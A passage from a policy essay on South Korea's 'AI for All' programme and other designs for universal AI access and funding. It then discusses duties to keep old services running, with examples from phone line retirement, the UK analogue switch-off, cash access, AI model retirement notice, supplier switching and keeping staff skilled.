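This year the state is supplying the equivalent of 512 Nvidia B200 chips. The ministry's plan for three winners was to give 256 to the highest-ranked group and 128 to each of the others, with room to adjust. From 2027 the state will pay for running the service nationwide. The ministry's draft budget set aside 250 billion won (roughly $170 million) for that year, including rent for about 2,000 B200s, which an official said could serve 10 million people a day (서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*). The National Assembly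 passed the budget on 2 December with the AI total of 9.4 trillion won intact, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*, so the 250 billion won was probably approved too.

Those figures imply 5,000 daily users per chip, or about 17 seconds of one chip's time per person per day. That could be enough for text chats, because a chip works on many requests at once. Agents need far more computing. If the average user needed ten times as much computing as the ministry assumes, the same chips would serve only a million people a day, about 2% of the population. When it is busy, a service can make people wait or move them to a smaller model without breaking a promise of no limits.

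At least half of the AI that each group of companies uses must come from Korean models that meet the government's standard for independent development. At least 30% must come from Korean models made by other companies, so SK Telecom, for example, can't rely only on its own. *Can AI be a public utility?* (Han, 2026) describes the 30% as additional to the half, which would leave at most a fifth for foreign models such as ChatGPT. The government allows foreign models only for work that Korean models can't do well, such as difficult reasoning.

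The companies must also keep the essential functions free after the state-funded computing runs out, as Bahk (2026) reports in *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*. It is unclear how they would pay for this. Adverts and paid features might cover the cost, but if they didn't, a company would have good reason to let the free version fall behind the paid one.

### A late argument about the price

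At a cabinet meeting on 1 December, two weeks before the launch, President Lee Jae-myung said he did not want the service to be wholly free because people undervalue free things. He said users should pay something, even if it is fully refunded. He also suggested giving people coupons and making the companies compete for them, since a company on a fixed subsidy has little reason to try hard. 최 (2026), in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*, expects officials to consider refunds in local currency, a kind of voucher that people spend at nearby shops.

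At the same meeting, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, still presented free use of a service close to the paid foreign ones as the programme's main attraction. 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026) also describes a free service, with vouchers under review. The ministry confirmed the launch date the next day, while the companies were doing their final checks (The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026)). The service will most likely launch free, with the price still under discussion.

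Lee's refund would make people pay first, which is hardest on those with the least money, and some will forget to claim it. Lee's coupon would cost the user nothing and pay the company only when someone chooses its service. But much of the money would go to people who already use AI, a weakness the coupon shares with the American broadband discount.

### Aims and objections

Kim Yong-beom, chief policy aide to South Korea's president, calls access to AI a "basic right". He argues that computing power differs from cash welfare because it helps people produce things. Officials also compare the ability to use AI with knowing arithmetic or Hangeul, the Korean alphabet, and warn that unequal access could widen economic and social divides. The government also wants a Korean AI industry. Haggard, a contributor to the Korea Economic Institute of America, describes the plan in *Why South Korea Is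 Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026) as Seoul's most ambitious bet on industrial policy in a generation.

The budget supports reading AI for All as industrial policy. The ministry planned to spend 3.85 trillion won in 2027 on about 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips to build top-level Korean models, about 15 times what it allotted to AI for All. The policy analyst Pranab Baruah, whom Han quotes, points to the quotas and calls the scheme "essentially an industrial policy".

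That is only an objection if residents get a worse service. Bae says AI for All has reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign AI, and that the complete version may not arrive until late 2027 (송 (2026), in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*). The 90% means little without knowing which test it refers to. Still, a good argument for the quotas is that the US government would find it much harder to switch off a Korean model running in Korea, although the chips are still American. When it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, every Korean user of Anthropic's two best models lost access to them.

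Other critics question the cost or say the state is duplicating its own work. Many of the foreign internet users who discussed the plan asked whether unlimited use could last. The National Assembly's budget office listed AI for All among several similar state projects, and said the plan's public-service agent most resembled the services a new government unit is supposed to build in-house. 서 (2026) reports in *"개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"* that this unit tried to hire 26 AI specialists and will probably end up with seven, partly because companies pay much more. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, argues that the state should buy Korean companies' services instead of building public chatbots itself, because its own products could crowd those companies out. AI for All already relies on companies, but start-ups outside the three groups now have to compete with a subsidised free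 product.

Privacy matters more for an agent that files tax returns than for a chatbot that suggests recipes. The companies will hold users' data, and may use it to improve their services if users consent or if the companies remove identifying details. They are also responsible for leaks, while the government says it will watch closely. 이 (2026), in *전국민 무료 ‘모두의 AI’ 내달 출시… 공공데이터 접근 권한 등 기준 정비해야*, argues that users should be able to see what permission they have given an assistant and which records it actually used. Worries about identity checks and liability have already led some Korean businesses to restrict AI agents, which can make access less useful, since an agent that can't get into a booking system can't book a ticket for its user.

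Haggard objects that a government can provide access by decree, but the capacity to evaluate how AI affects hiring, credit and public services "remains to be built". South Korea is better placed than most countries to build that capacity, because it has an AI safety institute and a general AI law, in full force since January 2026, that covers ten high-impact areas including health care and public services. But when journalists asked how the ministry would judge AI for All, an official said that technical benchmarks mattered less than users' experience, and that the number of users would probably be the deciding measure. The ministry might replace a service that has very few users.

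User numbers would fall if a chatbot were slow or annoying, but not if an agent wrongly told a widow she didn't qualify for a pension supplement, because she would probably believe it and keep using the service. To find that mistake, an official who knows the rules would have to check a random sample of the agent's answers. This would cost little compared with 2,000 chips, but the difficulty of hiring those 26 specialists suggests that money isn't the only obstacle.

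### Other designs

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested "universal basic compute" on a podcast in May 2024. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future AI model, which they could use, sell or donate to a cause such as cancer research. Because people could sell their share, it would be worth something even to those who don't want to use a chatbot.

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, proposes a "Right to AI". It compares access to AI with literacy and electricity, and calls for a basic level of capability to be widely available at little or no cost. Critics reply that this serves OpenAI. A government that guarantees AI has to get it from a supplier, and the company with the best-known chatbot is an obvious candidate. The criticism is fair, but the idea could still be good. Theodore Vail's "universal service" served AT&T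 too, and part of it was worth having. It would help to check whether a rival's model, or a downloadable one, would satisfy the right as well as ChatGPT would.

Kevin Frazier, who works on AI and law at the University of Texas, has proposed a federal "Token Floor", a minimum amount of AI use for everyone. A set amount is easier to write into law than a right to use AI, but its value and cost depend on the model. For example, a monthly floor of a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $20 per person on GPT-6 Astra and 20 cents on GPT-6 Luna at September 2026 prices. If all of America's roughly 270 million adults used their full allowance, the yearly bill would be about $65 billion with Astra and $650 million with Luna. For comparison, the Universal Service Fund's four programmes spent about $8.5 billion in 2024.

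Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has proposed an auction. When computing power is scarce, an auction lets small buyers bid openly instead of hoping that a supplier gets round to them. But the highest bid wins, and a clinic like Easton will not outbid a bank. Giving everyone the same amount of bidding money could get round this. That would be close to Altman's idea, since people would again hold equal claims on computing power that some would use and others would pass up.

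The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, among others, have argued for a publicly run AI option alongside companies' products. Switzerland has built part of such an option. In September 2025 two of its public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model whose weights anyone can download. It was well behind the best commercial models, and people still need a machine to run it on or somebody to run it for them. Public developers can be more open about how they train a model than companies usually are, but a government that runs a chatbot could influence its answers to voters' questions about the government.

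The table gives each idea in its simplest form. Several of the ideas are only sketches, so some entries follow the most natural reading, and a real programme might differ.

| Design | Who provides it | Who pays | What is guaranteed | Who chooses the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for All | Three Korean company groups | The state, plus adverts and paid extras | An unmetered chatbot and public-service agent | The companies, within quotas |
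| Token floor | Competing AI companies | Federal taxpayers | A minimum amount of use | The user |
| Right to AI | AI companies | Governments, companies or both | A basic level of capability | Whoever runs each scheme |
| Universal basic compute | Owners of data centres | Not settled | A share of computing power | The model's owner |
| Auction | Sellers of computing power | The winning bidders | A chance to bid | The bidder |
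| Publicly run AI | A public body | Taxpayers | A model open to everyone | The public body |

The column on what is guaranteed is probably the most important one for Weston. The clinic needs software that can read a chest X-ray to a set standard, but these designs guarantee only general-purpose AI. The clinic would also need a digital X-ray machine. A coupon it could spend on specialised software or equipment would help it more than unlimited use of a chatbot.

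### Charging data-centre and cloud companies

Any American guarantee of access to AI needs funding, and the Universal Service Fund gets its money from a levy on phone revenue, which is shrinking. Phone companies therefore want the large online services to contribute, and some people would also charge the companies that own data centres and sell cloud computing. In 2021 Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner and now its chair, argued for charging the big technology companies.

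The wording of the law is an obstacle to charging AI and cloud companies. The FCC can charge only companies that provide telecommunications, which the law defines as carrying information of the user's choosing, unchanged, between points the user specifies. A phone line does that, but a chatbot responds to a question with new content, and a cloud company mostly stores and processes data. Some cloud companies also sell private links between sites, which might count, but these are a small part of their business. In 2022 the FCC told Congress that its power to charge more kinds of companies was unclear and asked for legislation. Since 2024 the courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so a levy without new legislation might not survive a legal challenge.

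The companies reply that they already pay for networks. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have put billions into undersea cables, and the big video services place copies of popular films inside broadband companies' networks to cut traffic. The companies also say that people buy fast broadband to use their services, and that customers would end up paying the charge. A service can respond to a high charge by leaving the country. Twitch, a video-streaming site, left South Korea in February 2024 and blamed its network fees, which it said were ten times higher than in most other countries. Those fees went to network operators and not to a public fund, and Twitch had other reasons to cut its costs.

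A universal service levy could be much lower if it also covered cloud and AI sales. Suppose Congress added $180 billion of these yearly sales to the roughly $20 billion of phone revenue that the fund can now draw on. Raising $8 billion a year would then take a levy of about 4%, compared with the 48.3% proposed for early 2027. If Easton's provider passed on the full levy, the clinic's $3,500 bill for file summaries would rise by $140.

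Senators from both parties introduced a bill on these lines, the Lowering Broadband Costs for Consumers Act, in 2023 and again in 2025. It would direct the FCC to collect contributions from broadband providers and the largest online services. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill is also rather poorly suited to AI. The 2023 version covered online companies with more than $5 billion in yearly revenue that accounted for over 3% of the country's broadband traffic. Those thresholds fit a big video service, but a company that sells text chat could earn far more than $5 billion and still send too little data to qualify. Charging AI companies would require a test based on sales or computing power. Congress would also have to change what the fund pays for, or AI users would subsidise rural phone lines and school internet bills without anyone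 gaining access to AI.

### Would guaranteed access spread dependence?

Each of these designs, except perhaps the auction, would make AI cheaper or available to more people. People in the logic-puzzle experiment asked for help more often when it cost less, so a guarantee could use public money to spread dependence on AI.

How much this matters depends on what people would have done otherwise. Free software would replace nothing at Weston, which has no reader, but a pupil who would have done her own homework has something to lose. Bae said in September that South Koreans already use foreign AI services heavily (안 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "외산 AI와 차별화 못하면 '모두의 AI' 실패"*). Much of the harm from ordinary chatbots may therefore happen there with or without AI for All. The programme adds a stronger model with no limits, and the public-service agent.

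The agent is probably the less worrying of the two, since few people would miss the skill of filling in a benefits form. But people do need to know roughly what they are entitled to so that they can challenge a wrong refusal, and the agent could help by showing the rule it applied and the form it filled in.

The incentives around the Korean programme are a bigger concern. If the ministry judges the companies by their user numbers, the companies will want people to use AI as much as possible, whether or not it helps them. Lee has also suggested a "data dividend" that would reward people more the more they use the service, because their use improves it. A pupil who had the chatbot write all her essays would earn more than one who asked it for an occasional hint. Paying people to correct the AI's mistakes would give the companies more useful data and reward those who can still tell when it is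 wrong. The yearly review of each service could also test a sample of its younger users without the chatbot.

A token floor gives people a limited allowance, so they have some reason to save requests for when they need them. Unfortunately, counting tokens also favours copying answers over tutoring. Asking for an answer and copying it might take 600 tokens. A tutoring session of ten exchanges, each adding 200 tokens, takes about 11,000, because the model processes the whole conversation again at every turn. Discounts for repeated input would narrow the difference in price, but a family on a small allowance would still learn that tutoring uses it up faster. The law could exempt tutoring from the count, though somebody would have to decide what qualifies.

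Universal basic compute would best serve people who don't want AI, because they could sell their share and spend the money on a human tutor. But the poorest families would feel the most pressure to sell, and might end up with neither AI nor a tutor. The auction doesn't guarantee anyone access, so it would spread dependence on AI the least, but it would hurt people who already depend on AI when demand rises and the price jumps. A public model with downloadable weights, such as Apertus, protects its users if the supplier fails or a foreign government intervenes, but it doesn't help them keep their skills, because a pupil can copy from it as easily as from ChatGPT.

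The "Right to AI" could answer the objection if it covered teaching as well as software. Estonia is trying something similar with its AI Leap programme, which began giving upper-secondary students AI tools in 2025 and also trains their teachers. In the Maryland trial, grades fell after some classes got an official AI tutor, which is a reason to test students without the tools before expanding a scheme like this.

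A levy on AI sales may be the most promising way to address dependence on AI, because it would raise more money as people relied on AI more. Congress could reserve part of the revenue to pay for human work. A clinic that got subsidised X-ray software could also get paid hours from a radiologist, who would check a sample of its images and teach a nurse to read the simpler ones. If Easton already had someone who read X-rays, the money could help pay for her time, so the clinic would be less tempted to let her go.

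## Duties to keep services running and alternatives open

A clinic that pays a radiologist to check images can still work without software, but only while there are radiologists to hire. More generally, people can do without a new service only while the old way still exists. The old way usually ends because the company or office that runs it no longer wants to pay for two systems, not because anyone set out to abolish it. Telephone companies are at that point now, and their regulators have long experience of deciding when they may switch the old system off.

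### Retiring copper phone lines in the United States

Since 1943, section 214 of the Communications Act has required American carriers to get the FCC's permission before they stop serving a community. Many now want to retire their copper phone lines and offer calls over the internet or mobile networks instead. The FCC automatically approves such a request on the 31st day if the replacement service passes a test and the agency doesn't object. Other requests go through a slower review.

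| Test | What the carrier must show | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The replacement is about as good, handles emergency calls and works with important devices | First application after nearly eight years |
| 2018 | The carrier offers internet calling without a separate broadband plan, and a rival also offers a phone service | Eight times in nearly seven years |
| 2026 | At least one of five kinds of replacement, such as a mobile service, is available at every location | Replaces the other two |

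This history comes from the FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026), the order that created the newest test. The commissioners adopted it unanimously on 26 March, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Adopts Copper Retirement, Call Center Onshoring Orders* (2026). The order also lets carriers close old copper services to new customers without applying, and it overrides state rules that would require a carrier to keep running a service the FCC has allowed it to drop. That could matter in states like California, whose regulator refused in 2024 to release AT&T from its duty to offer basic phone service across most of its territory.

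The requirement to cover every location protects customers, but carriers certify their own compliance. The campaign group Public Knowledge asked the FCC to make carriers name the replacement at each address. The FCC called that an unreasonable burden and instead asked them to do so for the smallest practicable area, such as a census block or ZIP code. This looks too trusting, given that companies in the Connect America Fund certified many addresses where researchers then found no service on sale. Rural customers have the most to lose from a false certification. Commissioner Anna Gomez, who voted for the order, said in Telecompetitor's *FCC Reaches Deregulation Compromise to Hasten IP Transition* that the switch hits rural, remote, tribal and low-income communities hardest, because alternatives there are "least mature".

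The carriers' complaint about cost is also fair. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) mentions one company that reported spending about $6 billion a year on copper lines. The FCC's order cites an estimate that copper subscriptions fell by 81% between 2014 and 2024. If a network lost that share of its customers and its upkeep stayed the same, the cost per remaining customer would be more than five times as high. Subsidies don't cover the difference. The FCC's *Reforming the High-Cost Program for an All-IP Future* (2026) reports that payments from one programme supporting traditional rural phone lines fell from $741 million in 2015 to $202 million in 2025, because customers moved to broadband-only lines.

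It makes more sense to require that the old service stay open until the replacement works for the last people using it than to require that it run forever. The hard part, as Britain has discovered, is finding out whether the replacement works for them.

### Alarms and power cuts in Britain

Openreach, the BT subsidiary that runs most of Britain's phone lines, will close its old analogue network on 31 January 2027, and Virgin Media O2 and KCOM will close theirs later that year. Companies have moved more than 96% of 35.2 million landlines to digital service, which leaves up to 1.4 million (Jackson, 2026, *Telecoms Minister urges UK providers to complete analogue phone switch-off safely*). At the end of October, about a million of Openreach's lines had still to move, including those of roughly 300,000 business premises (Jackson, 2026, *Openreach warn 1 million analogue UK phone lines yet to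 make digital*).

Openreach postponed the original 2025 deadline mainly because of telecare, the alarms that let older or disabled people call for help by pressing a button on a pendant. About 1.8 million British households use them, according to Which?'s *Closing the Gaps*. Many older devices don't work properly over an internet line.

Two Virgin Media O2 customers died in 2023, each several days after their alarm failed following the switch. Comms Business' *Details emerge on incidents that halted digital switchover* reports that nobody has formally linked the deaths to the alarms. Both people had underlying health conditions, and the company said it had no reason to believe that the disconnections played a role. It paused the rollout. After an investigation, Ofcom (2025) found that the company had failed to record properly who had an alarm, and had disconnected alarm users who did not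 respond to its messages even though it knew the risk. This put thousands of people in danger. Ofcom fined the company £23.8 million, reduced from £34 million because it admitted the failings.

Problems continued after the fine. In September 2026 Ofcom secured promises from BT after finding, among other weaknesses, that BT's staff could make mistakes when checking whether a customer had a telecare alarm (Telecompaper's *Ofcom secures telecare customer commitments from BT*). A survey in the Local Government Association's *Digital switchover* found that 13 of 63 councils that provide alarms had upgraded fewer than half of them, or none.

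The last people to leave an old service are often those least able to respond to notices about it. Someone who ignores six letters about her phone line is more likely than her neighbours to be ill, confused or in hospital, so disconnecting customers who don't reply cuts off the people most at risk. Virgin Media now keeps contacting them instead. Similarly, the last clinics using an old AI model would probably be those with no technician to read the emails about replacing it.

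Households that miss the January 2027 deadline for the UK's analogue phone switch-off will get a temporary line for essential calls. Phone companies will pay Openreach at least £35 a month plus tax for each line (Jackson, 2026, *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off*). This is sensible because no household loses its phone overnight and the charge gives companies a reason to finish the switch. Business lines don't get the same protection, although some connect lift phones and fire alarms that their owners may have forgotten.

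An internet phone needs mains electricity, whereas an old corded phone draws its power from the telephone exchange and so works in a power cut. Since 2018 Ofcom has expected providers to offer a way to make emergency calls for at least an hour in a power cut, free to customers who depend on their landline. Ofcom's *Protecting access to emergency organisations when there is a power cut* (2018) points out that many people had already lost the protection of a corded phone without noticing. In 68% of homes with a landline, every phone was cordless, and cordless phones rarely work without mains power either.

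An hour of battery backup is long enough to fix a blown fuse, but not to get through a bad storm. Storm Arwen in November 2021 left nearly 4,000 British homes without electricity for more than a week. Ben Lake, who represents a rural Welsh constituency, has asked for the landline switchover to be delayed because of such cases (Mansfield (2026), in *MP calls for landline switchover delay over rural power-cut risks*), and the Digital Poverty Alliance supports a delay to 2030. A delay would help those homes for a while, but the copper network is becoming less reliable. A bigger battery would be better than a delay for homes with no mobile signal.

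The United States set a longer minimum but made customers pay for it. The FCC's *Ensuring Continuity of 911 Communications* (2015) required providers to offer home customers backup power lasting eight hours from 2016, and later backup power lasting 24. The rule expired on 1 September 2025, as FindLaw's *Backup power obligations* shows.

### Cash and paper

Cash is useful only if people can get it and shops accept it, and most laws protect one of these conditions better than the other. Since September 2024, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has required the largest banks to check what a community would lose before they close a branch or cash machine. If the closure would leave a significant gap, the bank must open a new facility to fill it before closing the old one. The regulator can fine banks that break the rule. British shops can still refuse cash.

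New York City has done the reverse, requiring most shops and restaurants to accept cash since November 2020, with fines of up to $1,000 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Enforcement depends partly on customer complaints, and the people who most need to pay in cash may be the least likely to complain. Norway requires banks to provide cash services and, since October 2024, has also required staffed shops to accept cash for purchases of up to 20,000 kroner (about $2,000), partly so that people can still buy food when payment systems fail.

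France's government had made foreigners apply online for certain residence permits. In June 2022 the country's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled that the government may do this only if it helps people who struggle with the website and offers another route to those who still can't use it. But in December 2024 France's official ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, reported that faults in the system were still causing applicants to lose their jobs and benefits.

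Denmark requires adults to receive official letters electronically unless they qualify for paper, for example because of a disability or because they have no computer at home. This exemption is useful only if someone delivers letters. The national postal company, PostNord, stopped doing so at the end of 2025 after about 400 years, and a private firm, Dao, has taken over. Similarly, a right to see a doctor who can work without AI would be useful only if such doctors were available.

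### Notice before a model goes

Unlike phone companies, which need permission to end a service, AI companies can withdraw a model without it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then restored it for paying customers after they protested. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Business customers usually get more notice. Anthropic's policy has been to give them at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In November 2025 it also promised to preserve the weights of such models for as long as the company exists, but a clinic cannot use a stored model unless somebody runs it.

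The closest binding rule covers medical devices, which in the EU include most X-ray software. Since January 2025, a manufacturer that expects to stop supplying a device must give regulators and its direct customers six months' warning if the loss could cause serious harm to patients. Easton would therefore have some protection if it were in the EU. But many software firms build their products on another company's general model. If that company gives 60 days' notice of withdrawing the model, the software firm can't give its own customers six months' notice unless it has negotiated a longer period.

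AI companies could object that old models occupy scarce chips. Suppose a retired model needs one server that rents for $24 an hour. Running it for six months costs about $105,000, which is $525 each for 200 clinics but $10,500 each for ten. As with copper, the cost per customer rises as fewer remain, though a shorter period limits the problem. The clinics could reasonably pay part of the bill. A six-month rule suits models that a supplier has knowingly sold for essential work, but would be excessive for a chatbot that suggests recipes. It would need exceptions for dangerous faults and government orders like the one against Fable 5.

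### Moving to another supplier

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers. Customers have to give at most two months' notice, and the provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days is technically impossible. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching at all. The Act's wording seems broad enough to cover many AI services sold over the internet.

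The Act helps a customer take its data and settings elsewhere, but it can't make a new model behave like the old one. Instructions that Easton has refined over a year may work badly with another supplier's software, and the clinic would struggle to tell. If it tried the new software on 100 patients known to have tuberculosis and the software detected 90, the true detection rate could be from about 83% to 94%, so the clinic would not know whether the software met WHO's 90% standard. Testing 1,000 such patients would narrow the range to roughly 88% to 92%. No small clinic has that many, but a health ministry could keep a shared set of images and test every supplier's software on it.

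Providers say that rules requiring them to help customers switch raise their costs and discourage discounts for long contracts. Both may be true, but providers pay most of the cost of building an export tool only once, and small suppliers gain customers who would otherwise be stuck with a big one. Bankruptcy needs a different remedy, because a failed company won't help anyone switch. Some business customers already pay a third party to hold a copy of their supplier's software and release it if the supplier collapses. A public buyer of X-ray software could insist on this arrangement and on the right to run the last version on its own machines.

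### Testing the fallback

Finance has the strictest rules on depending on technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for banks, insurers and similar firms since January 2025, requires them to test their continuity plans at least once a year. They must also have a tested plan for leaving each supplier that supports an important function. In November 2025 European supervisors published their first list of the suppliers the financial system relies on most, 19 companies that they now oversee directly. The list included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with the supervisors faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

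The law requires the bank, which knows what it can't do without, to have a fallback, and it gives supervisors some power over the supplier. Health care could adopt the same approach, but the annual tests mainly cover computer systems, and a hospital would also have to test whether its staff can work without the software.

Two half-days a year with the software off would be cheap for a clinic that has someone to read the images. Easton takes 60 chest X-rays a day, so its radiologist would have 60 to read without the software each year. She can read about 100 a day, so this would take a little over half a day of her time, or $300 a year at $500 a day. A clinic with no reader would have to send its images to someone elsewhere, and it should rehearse that too, including what happens when the internet is down. When Ofcom consulted on its one-hour rule, the phone company Verizon objected that a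 battery in the home is useless if the power cut also disables the equipment down the street. Verizon was arguing for a weaker rule, but its point is a good reason to test everything the backup depends on.

### Design that supports learning

Almost no laws require software to leave its users more capable. The closest thing is probably the British education department's product standards for AI in schools. A January 2026 update asks developers to protect pupils' thinking skills, for instance by offering help in steps before giving a full answer. The standards are guidance, and they influence developers mainly through what schools choose to buy. Companies have also acted voluntarily. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks questions and gives hints, but pupils can turn it off at any time.

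A company could fairly object that a slower assistant loses customers to a faster one, and a general rule would annoy the many people who just want a letter written. These objections are much weaker where an institution chooses the product. A school or teaching hospital can specify that learners must commit to their own answer before seeing the software's, and every bidder then faces the same condition. This adds some time to each task. In the Turkish trial, ready-made solutions did harm but hints did not, so the extra time is probably worthwhile, though the poor results in Maryland are a reason to check.

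### Who should keep people skilled

Britain's alarm failures show how a duty can be neglected when it is split between organisations. Virgin Media O2 ran the phone line, a different company supplied the alarm, and often a council paid for it. Each could say that checking whether the alarm still worked was partly someone else's job. Staff skills could be neglected in the same way, because the AI company designs the software, the hospital sets the rota and the state licenses the staff.

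The AI company is the worst placed to keep people skilled. It can't see whether Easton's nurse has ever read an X-ray unaided, and it earns more if she relies on its product. It can reasonably be expected to give notice, help customers leave and offer a setting that hides the AI's score until she has recorded her own. Employers control how the work is done, but they have too little reason to pay for practice because trained staff may leave. The state can require every employer to provide practice, so that no hospital loses out by doing it.

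American law already does something like this for mammograms. A doctor who interprets them must have read at least 960 in the previous 24 months. Clinics must comply to keep their certificates, and the Food and Drug Administration enforces the rule. Similarly, an airline may not roster a pilot who hasn't made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. The mammogram rule counts images read with AI's help, so protecting unaided skill would take a small change, such as requiring doctors to read some of the 960 before seeing the software's opinion.

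Choosing the number would be harder. For a radiologist who reads 50,000 images in two years, 960 images is about 2% of the total, far below the 20% practice rule in Park and colleagues' simulation. The right number probably differs between tasks, and a regulator could start with a low one and raise it if test results fell.

Rules like these keep skilled people in practice, but they don't produce new ones. A hospital has little reason to train a beginner to do work that software already does, and a country with 19 radiologists can't wait for its clinics to start training more. The state should pay for training places, because it already pays to train many doctors and would have to find replacements if nobody could read an X-ray during a long outage.
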